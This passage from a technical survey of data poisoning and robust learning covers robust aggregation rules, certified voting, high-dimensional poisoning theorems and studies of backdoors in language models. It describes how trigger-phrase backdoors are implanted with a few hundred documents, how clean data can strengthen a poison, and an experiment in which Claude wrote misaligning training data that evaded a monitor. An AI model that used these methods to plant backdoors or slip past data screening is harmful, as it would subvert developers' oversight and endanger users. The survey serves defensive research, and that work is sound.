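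| variance at most 1 in every direction | $d/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

These figures leave out constants, and the sample size in the second row also leaves out logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the efficient methods' error for normal data is about twice the optimum, and Kamath cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the extra factor. The sample size is a more practical obstacle, since with 10,000 coordinates the first row requires about 100 million points and the second about a million.

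If the variance is bounded but extreme values are common, the ordinary mean has another weakness, even without an attacker. Reducing its chance of failure from 1% to one in a million makes its error bound 100 times as large. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) prove in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that filtering nearly avoids this problem. Filtering's error depends on the chance of failure in nearly the same way as the ordinary mean's does for normal data, where the same reduction less than doubles the relevant term.

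The method depends on knowing how much the genuine data should vary. If the variance in some direction is 100 and the learner does not know whether genuine data would vary that much, it has no reason to remove anything. For Gaussian data with an unknown covariance matrix, the learner can look for irregularities in fourth powers instead of squares, but the number of samples it needs then grows with $d^2$.

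### Robust training

Training a model by gradient descent involves estimating a mean at every step. When $n$ computers, or workers, share the training, the server combines their gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$ with a rule $F$ and updates the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma F(g_1,\dots,g_n),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Ordinarily $F$ is the average. Robust training replaces it with a rule that tolerates up to $f$ bad gradients. The last column shows what each rule returns for the one-dimensional gradients 2, 3, 3, 3 and 104 with $f=1$:

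| Rule | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| average | $\frac1n\sum_i g_i$ | 23 |
| coordinate-wise trimmed mean | in each coordinate, drop the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and average the rest | 3 |
| geometric median | the $z$ that minimises $\sum_i\lVert z-g_i\rVert$ | 3 |
| Krum | the $g_i$ with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours | 3 |
| clipped mean | shorten every gradient longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then average | 3.2 with $\tau=5$ |
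| SMEA | of all groups of $n-f$ gradients, average the one with the smallest maximum variance in any direction | 2.75 |

Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, returns a single worker's gradient, so it loses the noise reduction that comes from averaging. With the clipped mean, no worker can move the result by more than $2\tau/n$, but a small $\tau$ also distorts honest gradients. Some versions clip each gradient's distance from an earlier estimate instead of its length. SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging) directly minimises the quantity that spectral filtering checks, but with 100 workers and $f=20$, there are more than $10^{20}$ groups to compare.

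### False gradients and false data

A Byzantine worker can send any vector, whereas a poisoned worker follows the training procedure correctly but on false data. Only poisoning fits the form $D'=A(D)$. Defences against Byzantine workers also cover poisoning, because a Byzantine worker could send any gradient that a poisoned worker would. These defences might be needlessly cautious, however, if false data can do much less damage than false gradients.

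Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, show that in one setting, false data can do just as much. Each of $N$ users has a dataset $D_n$ and a personal model $\theta_n$, and all of them share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n,D_n)+\sum_n \mathcal R(\rho,\theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal L_n$ measures how badly a personal model fits its user's data and $\mathcal R$ penalises its distance from the global one. If $\mathcal R$ is the squared distance, the best global model is the average of the personal models. If $\mathcal R$ is the plain distance, it is their geometric median.

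The theorem shows that an attacker can steer the global model to a given target with false gradients if and only if false data can bring it arbitrarily close to that target. It requires the losses $\mathcal L_n$ to be convex, the learning rate to be constant, and the attacker's gradients to converge. It also requires that any user who supplies enough honest data will get a personal model close to the one that generated those data, which Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for linear and logistic regression.

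The proof turns the gradient attack into a dataset in two steps. Suppose the models have one parameter, ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and the penalty is the squared distance between each personal model and the global model. To move the global model to 1, the attacker needs to send the gradients of a user whose personal model is 11, because the average of ten 0s and one 11 is 1. The attacker therefore answers many questions as a model with parameter 11 would, and submits the answers as its data. The system then learns 11 as the attacker's personal model, which moves the global model to 1.

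In linear regression with the squared penalty, this can take a single data point, although its size grows with the number of users, so a simple check for outliers might catch it. About $N^2$ points of ordinary size have the same effect. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested an attack meant to make the global model classify every handwritten 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded against ten honest users with 6,000 images each when the penalty was the squared distance, and 2,000 false data points were enough. The gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty was the plain distance.

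The equivalence also extends impossibility results from gradients to data. Suppose $F$ of the $N$ users are malicious, and the learner must estimate the average honest model with an error of at most $C$ times the largest difference between two honest models. Then $C$ must be at least $F/(N-F)$. For the votes of ten accounts, seven 0s and three 1s, this is 3/7, twice the unavoidable error of 3/14. The bound is larger because this guarantee allows no error when the honest users all agree. The three 1s might be fake, so the learner has to answer exactly 0 and can't choose the midpoint.

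Deep networks don't meet the conditions, because many parameter settings compute the same function and data can't single out one of them. The theory still applies if only the last layer is trained and the attacker can make inputs that produce any values it wants at that layer. Farhadkhani and colleagues report a successful attack of this kind on an image classifier.

In this setting the server simply adds up the gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, which they first circulated in 2024, study servers that use a robust rule. They assume that the honest workers' average loss $Q$ is smooth and satisfies

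$$\lVert\nabla Q(\theta)\rVert^2\ge 2\mu\,\big(Q(\theta)-Q^*\big),$$

where $Q^*$ is the lowest possible loss. This condition allows some non-convex functions, but it means that the loss can be flat only at its minimum. They also assume that the honest workers' expected gradients differ from their common average by at most $\zeta^2$ in mean squared distance, so $\zeta$ measures heterogeneity.

Their algorithm has each worker send a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, which reduces the sampling noise that false messages could hide in. The server then takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. With $f$ Byzantine workers, the excess loss eventually falls to order

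$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm of this general type can guarantee an error of smaller order, even when the $f$ workers are only poisoned. So protecting against arbitrary gradients as well raises the guaranteed final error by at most a constant factor. That factor could be large. With 100 workers, 10 of them corrupted, the lower bound is about $0.03\,\zeta^2/\mu$ and the algorithm's guarantee is about $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$.

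A coordinate-wise rule can be optimal here, even though it loses a factor of $\sqrt d$ in mean estimation, because $\zeta^2$ adds up the differences over all coordinates and so usually grows with $d$ already. A learner given only this total must handle the case where all of the variation is in one direction, where an attacker could exploit it fully. Spectral filtering does better because it uses a bound on the variance in each direction.

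Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider false points scattered among otherwise honest workers. In their method, each worker trims the gradients of its own points, and the server then trims the results. If $b$ of each worker's $m$ points are false, the error increases by order $\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of one worker's genuine points vary. An attacker who controls 5% of all the data does more harm by corrupting 5% of the workers completely than by corrupting 5% of every worker's data if the data vary more between workers than within each worker.

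### A gap in generalisation

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, find that Byzantine workers can do more damage than poisoned ones after all. They study the generalisation error, which is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the honest training data. One way to bound it is to ask how much the loss on any given input can change if a single honest training point changes. (This is called uniform stability, and has nothing to do with the condition used in spectral filtering.) For convex losses and the SMEA rule, $f$ misbehaving workers increase this sensitivity by an amount of order

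$$\frac{f}{n-f}\ \text{ under poisoning,}\qquad\text{and at least}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\ \text{ under Byzantine attack,}$$

where the Byzantine result requires at least a third of the workers to be Byzantine. With 15 workers, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1 if $f=5$, and about 0.9 and 2.6 if $f=7$.

The attack in the proof works as follows for $f=5$ and a model with one parameter. Five honest workers always send the gradient $C$, the largest any data point can produce, and five others send $-C$, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine workers send $2C$. SMEA averages the group of ten gradients with the least variance, which is now the five $C$s and the five $2C$s, and returns $1.5C$. But the Byzantine workers see all the messages, and if a single honest data point is different, they start sending enormous values. SMEA discards these, and its output falls to almost 0. The final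 model therefore depends heavily on one data point.

Poisoned workers can't do this. No data point produces a gradient of $2C$, and poisoned workers must choose their data before training, so they can't react to what the honest workers send.

The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the error. A model's excess loss on new data is at most the sum of its generalisation error and its optimisation error, which measures how far training falls short of the best fit to the honest data. Bounding the optimisation error only requires knowing how wrong each step's direction can be, and in the worst case false data can distort that direction about as much as arbitrary gradients can. Generalisation also depends on how sensitively the attackers respond to individual data points. This issue doesn't arise in the main theorems of Farhadkhani and colleagues, where workers draw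 fresh data at every step rather than reusing a fixed training set.

It is less clear how large the gap is in practice. Boudou and colleagues construct an example in which the generalisation error is exactly the sensitivity divided by $4(n-f)$, or 1/40 of the sensitivity with 15 workers and $f=5$. In simulations of a one-parameter model with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack caused more generalisation error than the worst poisoning for every $f$ from 1 to 7. It is still unknown whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

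Boudou and colleagues suggest closing this gap by using zero-knowledge proofs to make Byzantine behaviour impossible. These cryptographic proofs let a worker show that its gradients come from data it committed to beforehand, without revealing the data. The worker could still have committed to false data, so the server would also need a robust rule.

### Voting

All these guarantees concern the model as a whole, so they are little help against a targeted attack. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a method that certifies individual predictions for any kind of classifier, including deep networks. It splits the training data into many separate parts, assigning each point by a fixed rule that depends only on that point. It then trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. Training must be deterministic, so that a model changes only if its part of the data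 does.

Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an email, 70 for spam and 30 for legitimate. Adding or deleting one training point affects one part, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the lead of 40 by at most 2. After any 19 additions or deletions, spam still wins by at least 51 to 49, even if the attacker knows which email is the target. Replacing a point can affect two parts, the one that held the old point and the one that receives the new one, so the guarantee covers only nine replacements.

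The certificate shows that the vote would have been the same on the true dataset, but not that a single model trained on all of the true data would give the same answer. Each of the 100 models learns from only about 1% of the data, so it is likely to be less accurate than that single model. Splitting the data into more parts lets the vote tolerate more false points but makes each model worse. If an attacker adds 10,000 documents to a dataset of a million, even a unanimous vote is safe only with more than 20,000 models, each trained on about 50 documents. The method is therefore better suited to a small number of false points than to a fixed percentage of the data.

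### Attackers who adapt during training

Voting assumes that the attacker tampers with the data once, before training. A company that keeps updating a model on its users' feedback faces attackers who can see how the model responds and use that to choose their next contribution. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for this situation. The learner receives one point at a time and updates its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the attacker chooses the new point after seeing everything so far. Otherwise, the point is genuine.

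Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm that the attacker wants to maximise. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average harm is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z\big]-\lambda(\theta)+\ell(\theta)\Big\},$$

where $z$ ranges over the points the attacker may submit. To see why, add up the expression in braces over many steps. The $\lambda$ terms cancel between one step and the next, so only the total harm and two leftover terms remain, and the leftovers become negligible when divided by the number of steps. The average harm therefore can't exceed the largest value the expression can take.

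For example, suppose the learner estimates a mean with the rule $\theta'=(1-\gamma)\theta+\gamma z$. Genuine points average 0, the attacker supplies 10% of the points, each at most 1, and the harm is $\theta$ itself. With $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\gamma$, everything in the braces cancels except $0.1z$, which is at most 0.1. The attacker therefore can't push the average estimate above 0.1, however it times its contributions, but it can reach 0.1 by always submitting 1.

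Finding a good $\lambda$ is harder for other problems. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which turn the search into a convex optimisation problem for mean estimation and linear classifiers. They also use the certificates to design defences, choosing the learning rate and the amount of regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) that give the best balance between ordinary accuracy and a low certificate across several related datasets. For a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they make this choice using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. In their image experiments, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, none of the attacks they tried did more harm than the certificate allowed.

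Their last experiment concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. HelpSteer is a public dataset of prompts and answers with human ratings from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues ran each prompt and answer through BERT, an older language model, and kept the 30 directions in which the output varied most. They then trained a linear model to predict the ratings from these. As in the image experiments, they compared combinations of five learning rates, from 0.00005 to 0.005, and five regularisation strengths, from 0.003 to 0.06.

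For both helpfulness and correctness, poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable to adaptive attackers, and the certificates were correspondingly high. The settings that Bose and colleagues' method selected had lower certificates. BERT stayed fixed, so the attacker could influence only the final linear layer. Bose and colleagues leave certificates for deep reward models to future work.

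## Do the guarantees survive in large models?

Robust training limits how far a minority of false gradients can move the model in any single step, but this does not guarantee that the finished model will be close to the ideal one. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that if a linear model has enough parameters, a small minority of poisoned points can hold it at any setting the attacker chooses, even when every training step uses a robust rule.

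### One false point

Without a defence, a single point is enough. A linear regression with parameters $\alpha$ predicts the label $y$ of an input $x$ as $\alpha\cdot x$. Its loss on that point is $\frac12(\alpha\cdot x-y)^2$, which has the gradient

$$(\alpha\cdot x-y)\,x.$$

The gradient inversion lemma states that for any parameters $\alpha$ and any vector $g$, some data point has exactly the gradient $g$ at $\alpha$. The point with $x=g$ and $y=\alpha\cdot g-1$ works, because $\alpha\cdot x-y=1$ and so the gradient $(\alpha\cdot x-y)x$ equals $g$.

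An attacker who wants training to end at $\alpha$ adds up the honest gradients at $\alpha$ and submits a point whose gradient there is minus that sum. The gradients then sum to zero at $\alpha$, and since the loss is bowl-shaped, $\alpha$ is its minimum. Suppose the honest points $(x,y)$ are $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,6)$, so the true slope is 2, and the attacker wants a slope of −5. The honest gradients at −5 are −7, −28 and −63, which sum to −98. The attacker therefore needs a gradient of 98, and the lemma gives the point $(98,-491)$. The least-squares slope through all four points is exactly −5.

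An input of 98 is easy to spot when the others lie between 1 and 3, and a limit on input size would rule it out. Hoang also states the lemma for logistic regression, which turns $\alpha\cdot x$ into the probability of a yes-or-no label, but the lemma doesn't hold in general there. For example, with a single parameter equal to 1, no data point has a gradient below about −0.28.

### Holding a defended model in place

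Hoang's main theorem concerns training with the geometric median or the clipped mean of the individual points' gradients. Suppose there are $H$ honest points and $P$ poisoned ones, and the number of parameters satisfies

$$d\;\ge\;169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}.$$

Then for any target $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-2/d$ over the draw of the honest data, the attacker can choose its $P$ points so that $\alpha$ is a stationary point. This means that the combined gradient at $\alpha$ is zero, so training that reaches $\alpha$ stays there. The theorem assumes that:

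- the model is a linear or logistic regression, trained without regularisation;
- the honest inputs are independent draws from a distribution that favours no direction;
- the attacker can choose both the inputs and the labels of its points;
- $d$ is at least 1,024 and $H$ is at least $6272\,d\ln d$.

The honest labels hardly matter, because the proof relies on the directions of the honest inputs.

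To attack the geometric median, the attacker only needs to draw ordinary-looking inputs and label each one $\alpha\cdot x$, which is what the target model would predict. These points have zero gradient at $\alpha$. Each gradient pulls on the geometric median with a force of 1, as with the bead in the Tournesol example, so $P$ gradients at zero can hold it there against any force up to $P$. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest data.

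The honest points pull the other way, but weakly. Each honest gradient is a multiple of its input $x$, so it lies along a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, including the direction from $\alpha$ to the true parameters. The cosine of the angle is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for 10,000 parameters. So each honest pull is mostly sideways, and the sideways pulls largely cancel. Hoang proves that the average honest pull has length at most $12/\sqrt d$. Allowing for random variation raises the 12 to 13, and the attacker wins if $13H/\sqrt d\le P$, which is the theorem's condition.

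If about 1 point in 100 is poisoned, $H/P=100$ and the theorem applies from $169\times100^2$, or about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that larger linear models trained on web data are highly insecure. As stated, the theorem hardly applies to datasets of ordinary size, because at 1.7 million parameters its last assumption requires about 150 billion honest points. But its constants are loose. For linear regression without noise, the average honest pull is about $0.8/\sqrt d$, so with a million honest points and 10,000 poisoned ones, the attack on the geometric median works from about 6,400 parameters.

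This agrees with the earlier example of mean estimation in 10,000 dimensions, where replacing 1% of the data moved the geometric median by about 1. It is also consistent with the guarantee that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for robust training, because they assumed a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ. Here each data point counts as a separate sender, and the mean squared length of an honest gradient is about $d$ times the squared distance to the true parameters, so no fixed limit holds for all parameter values.

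Some questions remain open even for linear models. Training can stop at a stationary point, but the theorem doesn't show that it gets there. In linear regression with the clipped mean, the clipped gradients are the slopes of a convex function, so every stationary point minimizes that function. This isn't guaranteed with the geometric median. For logistic regression with the clipped mean, the proof also relies on the lemma in a case where the lemma doesn't hold.

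The theorem shows a weakness of two popular rules for combining gradients, and Hoang suggests that in high dimension no reasonable rule may be safe. Such a limit can't apply to every learner. If the honest labels contain no noise, the true parameters fit all $H$ honest points exactly, while any other setting fits at most $d-1$ of them plus the $P$ poisoned ones. A learner with unlimited computing time could therefore recover the true parameters by searching for the setting that fits the most points.

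### Using fewer parameters

If extra parameters help the attacker, a learner could ignore some of its inputs. Hoang tested this on artificial data in which each input coordinate mattered less than the one before, with true parameters $1, 1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt3$ and so on. The data had 5,000 honest points, with 5,000 coordinates for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The learner used only the first $d$ coordinates and combined gradients using the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, which the theorem doesn't cover. The attacker sent large gradients that pushed the model away from the true parameters.

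As the dimension $d$ grew, the error first fell and then rose, eventually exceeding that of an untrained model. The best $d$ was smaller when there was more poison. In linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned points among 5,002 did serious damage. The coordinate-wise median was more robust, but poisoning less than 1% of the data still harmed it badly, even in logistic regression with 1,000 parameters. Part of the error in logistic regression came from overfitting, which also occurred without an attacker.

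Hoang found the same U-shaped curves on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Hoang turned each image into $d$ random features and trained a linear classifier with $10d$ parameters on them, using the trimmed mean. This amounts to a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and fixed. The largest models did very poorly, although no setting had more than 1% poison and one had just a single poisoned gradient in each batch of about 1,000.

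All of these experiments used false gradients instead of false data. This makes no difference for linear regression, by the lemma, but the classifier results may overstate what an attacker could do by submitting images.

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks in which every layer learns. In these networks, some gradients may not correspond to any data point, and honest gradients favour some directions, depending on the architecture and the data. Hoang argues informally that the threshold for a classifier with $k$ labels could be of order $kH^2/P^2$, and expects it to be higher in practice. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 1% poison and ignoring constants, the threshold would be about a billion parameters. This is only a rough guess, and developers usually train language models on ordinary averages of gradients anyway, so experiments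 are needed to find out how vulnerable these models are.

### 250 documents

Most guarantees in robust learning assume that the attacker controls at most a certain fraction of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm depends on this fraction. If it did, large models would be fairly safe from outsiders, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could write.

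The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

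Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

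With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. In all the models, the backdoor started working at a similar stage of training, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

A different attack gave the same result. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into one batch, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate training steps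 on poisoned data.

The experiments also covered fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The attack taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed, and the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo were similar.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers apply before release. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes a model carry out a complicated plan might need more documents.

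### When number and share move together

Other studies report that the share of poisoned data has a strong effect. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by poisoning preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Their trigger was the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of a user's question. One attack poisoned 3% of a dataset to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Another swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of a different dataset to make models less helpful, truthful, honest or likely to follow instructions.

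The first attack raised the rate of mentions, averaged over the four topics, by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The attack that swapped answers reduced helpfulness and instruction-following much more than honesty. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

To study the effect of the share, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% in three models and found a log-linear relation, in which the logarithm of the rate of mentions rises in a straight line with the poisoned share $r$. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fit was

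$$\ln(\text{rate})=143.37\,r-7.41,$$

so each additional percentage point of poison made mentions about four times as common. Fu and colleagues infer that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their formula implies otherwise, since a share of 0.01% would raise the rate by only about 1.4% of its original value. The formula also can't hold over the whole range. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, it predicts a rate above 100% when 3% of the data are poisoned.

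Because the dataset had a fixed size, doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubled their number. PoisonBench's results therefore don't show which of the two matters, and they don't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues. The same is true of an experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment means that training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, it appeared when the share of bad examples reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%, or 1,500 to 4,500 examples.

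### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, kept the poisoned data fixed and added clean data, which separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. They found that adding clean data can make a poison much stronger.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples without a word of German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists, and it never answered questions in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. (Traits can pass from one copy of a model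 to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning.)

The additional training steps don't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced a German rate of at most 4%. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at about 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

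The effect isn't limited to subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured, with the trigger | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| number lists from a German-speaking model | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| outdated bird names | answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| answers that cheat on a task's grading | misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
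| digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third row, the trigger was an instruction to care only about passing the grading. Developers can add such instructions during training, hoping the model will cheat only when told to. The dataset had 970 examples throughout, so the mixture contained a fifth as much poison as the poison-only set and still did more harm. The last row is for a small image classifier trained on MNIST, which shows that the effect doesn't require a language model.

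Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned number lists, the trigger (the name Michael) always appears together with the task (continuing a list), so the data don't reveal which of them goes with German. Let $u$ be how much German the student attributes to the task and $v$ how much it attributes to the name. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones of the same kind, training minimises

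$$n_p(u+v-1)^2+n_c\,u^2+a\,u^2+c\,v^2.$$

The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. The name is a small part of the prompt, so relying on it takes a larger change to the model, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Solving for $v$ gives

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}.$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so $v$ determines how much German the student produces. With their illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives $v\approx0.03$, because the student attributes nearly all of the German to the task. When 100,000 clean examples are added, the task can no longer account for the German, and $v$ rises to about 0.76.

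The formula also predicts that clean data help only if they resemble the poisoned task. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the German rate to zero, though in the grading experiment some unrelated datasets still had a weaker effect. The formula predicts a minimum amount of poison too, and with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. But it doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, or why the language models' results depended on the training algorithm. The language-model experiments also covered only two small models and no pretraining.

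Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference, probably because their data already contrasted requests that had the trigger with requests that didn't. In their fine-tuning experiment, every harmful request that included the trigger and got a compliant answer had a counterpart that lacked the trigger and got a refusal.

### Data that pass a screen

These results are a problem for anyone who checks data one batch at a time. An auditor could fine-tune a test model on the 5,000 number lists, find nothing wrong, and approve them for a mixture in which they create a backdoor. Reading the lists wouldn't help either, since they contain only numbers.

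In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Nobody deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is one of several defences. An outside attacker who couldn't practise against the monitor would face a harder task.

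Screening can miss harmful training data even when nobody designed the data to evade it. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two automatic classifiers screened datasets that taught a model false facts. Each dataset had two versions, only one of which made the model misaligned. The classifiers flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any dataset and couldn't tell the versions apart, although they flagged most examples of bad medical advice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment from data that were appropriate in their original context.

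Other results on filtering are more encouraging. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to emergent misalignment. Filtering by these estimates, or by how harmful each example looked, could weaken the misalignment substantially. The estimates worked best on the model that had produced them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that reads a dataset and predicts, before training, whether it will make a given model worse in a particular way. The system performs well above chance and flags some problematic examples that a leading model misses when used as a classifier. Neither method is guaranteed to work against an attacker who knows about it.

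### Do the experiments contradict the theorems?

The results of these experiments don't contradict any theorem about robust learners, because the language models were trained without a robust rule. In theory, a single point can already do unlimited damage to a plain average.

A robust rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented the backdoors either. Many guarantees limit only the average error on the true data, where the trigger almost never appears. Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound for targeted attacks fits this case better, because it relies on inputs so rare that the attacker can outnumber their genuine copies. A made-up trigger has no genuine copies, so there is no obvious reason why the attacker would need more documents as the dataset grows. If a model can learn a rare fact from 250 documents, it can presumably learn a false one from the same number.

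The dilution result is consistent with the guarantees. A guarantee limits the effect of the worst attack at each poisoned share, and although that limit usually tightens as the share falls, the effect of one particular attack can still rise. The 5,000 number lists on their own did far less damage than the worst attack possible with 5,000 examples, and adding the clean lists made them more effective. The experiments do refute the informal assumption that diluting a poison always weakens it.

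### Is a safe large model impossible?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. They reason that high accuracy requires a lot of data. The English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words, and all books together contain perhaps 10 trillion, though many books are unreliable. If a billion people each write 300 words a day on their devices, in a decade they produce about a hundred times as many words as all those books contain. Developers who want the most accurate model therefore use text from strangers, some of whom are malicious. The honest writers also disagree with one another. Accuracy seems to require very large models as well, which memorise much of this text.

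Training repeatedly averages gradients from different people, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think secure training is unlikely to be easier than secure mean estimation. Secure mean estimation has proven limits, which get worse as disagreement and the number of dimensions increase. The researchers conclude that security will always greatly reduce accuracy, and call for a moratorium on the rushed deployment of large models.

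The limits on mean estimation are proven, but the comparison with training is not. Errors in the gradients may have little effect on what a model writes, and a learner might find a good model without estimating every mean accurately. The limits also depend on the attacker's share of the data. At 0.00016%, the bound based on disagreement rules out only errors smaller than about two millionths of the length of the largest possible honest vector, so it can't explain why 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. The argument is strongest where attackers produce a considerable part of the data, as fake accounts can on social media.

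One response is to control where the data come from. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a rough research note about attackers who want an AI system to be secretly loyal to them. It recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. They could then filter the data before training and use the record to guide audits of the finished model. The note predicts that audits without such a record will ultimately be insufficient. It also suggests keeping the details of the filters secret, so that attackers would not get the practice that Claude had in the experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues.

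A reliable record shrinks the attack family, because nobody can insert or alter data unnoticed once the record is made. But it doesn't show whether a document was already poisoned when it arrived. Knowing the source helps more if the learner also limits each source's influence. Hoang proposes computing one gradient per source and combining these with a robust rule, so that a source gains no extra weight by submitting more data. Hoang conjectures that if every honest source supplies $N$ points, a model needs about $N$ times as many parameters before the attack succeeds. This assumes that attackers can't pose as many sources, but 250 documents could come from 250 accounts.

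Defenders can also remove possible triggers. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all their number lists, the German answers disappeared in every setting they tried. They suggest standardising templates and other marks of origin before mixing data from different sources, but haven't tested this. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may not know what to delete.

Levine and Feizi's voting method provides a guarantee against a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the trigger. Adding 250 documents can change at most 250 votes, so it could not overturn a unanimous vote of 501 separately trained models. If the models split the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, each would get about half a billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

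## What happens to a Bayesian who ignores the attacker?

For a Bayesian learner, the ideal estimate $T(D)$ is the posterior distribution over the parameters given the true dataset. A Bayesian who ignores the attacker applies Bayes' rule to the observed dataset as if it were the true one.

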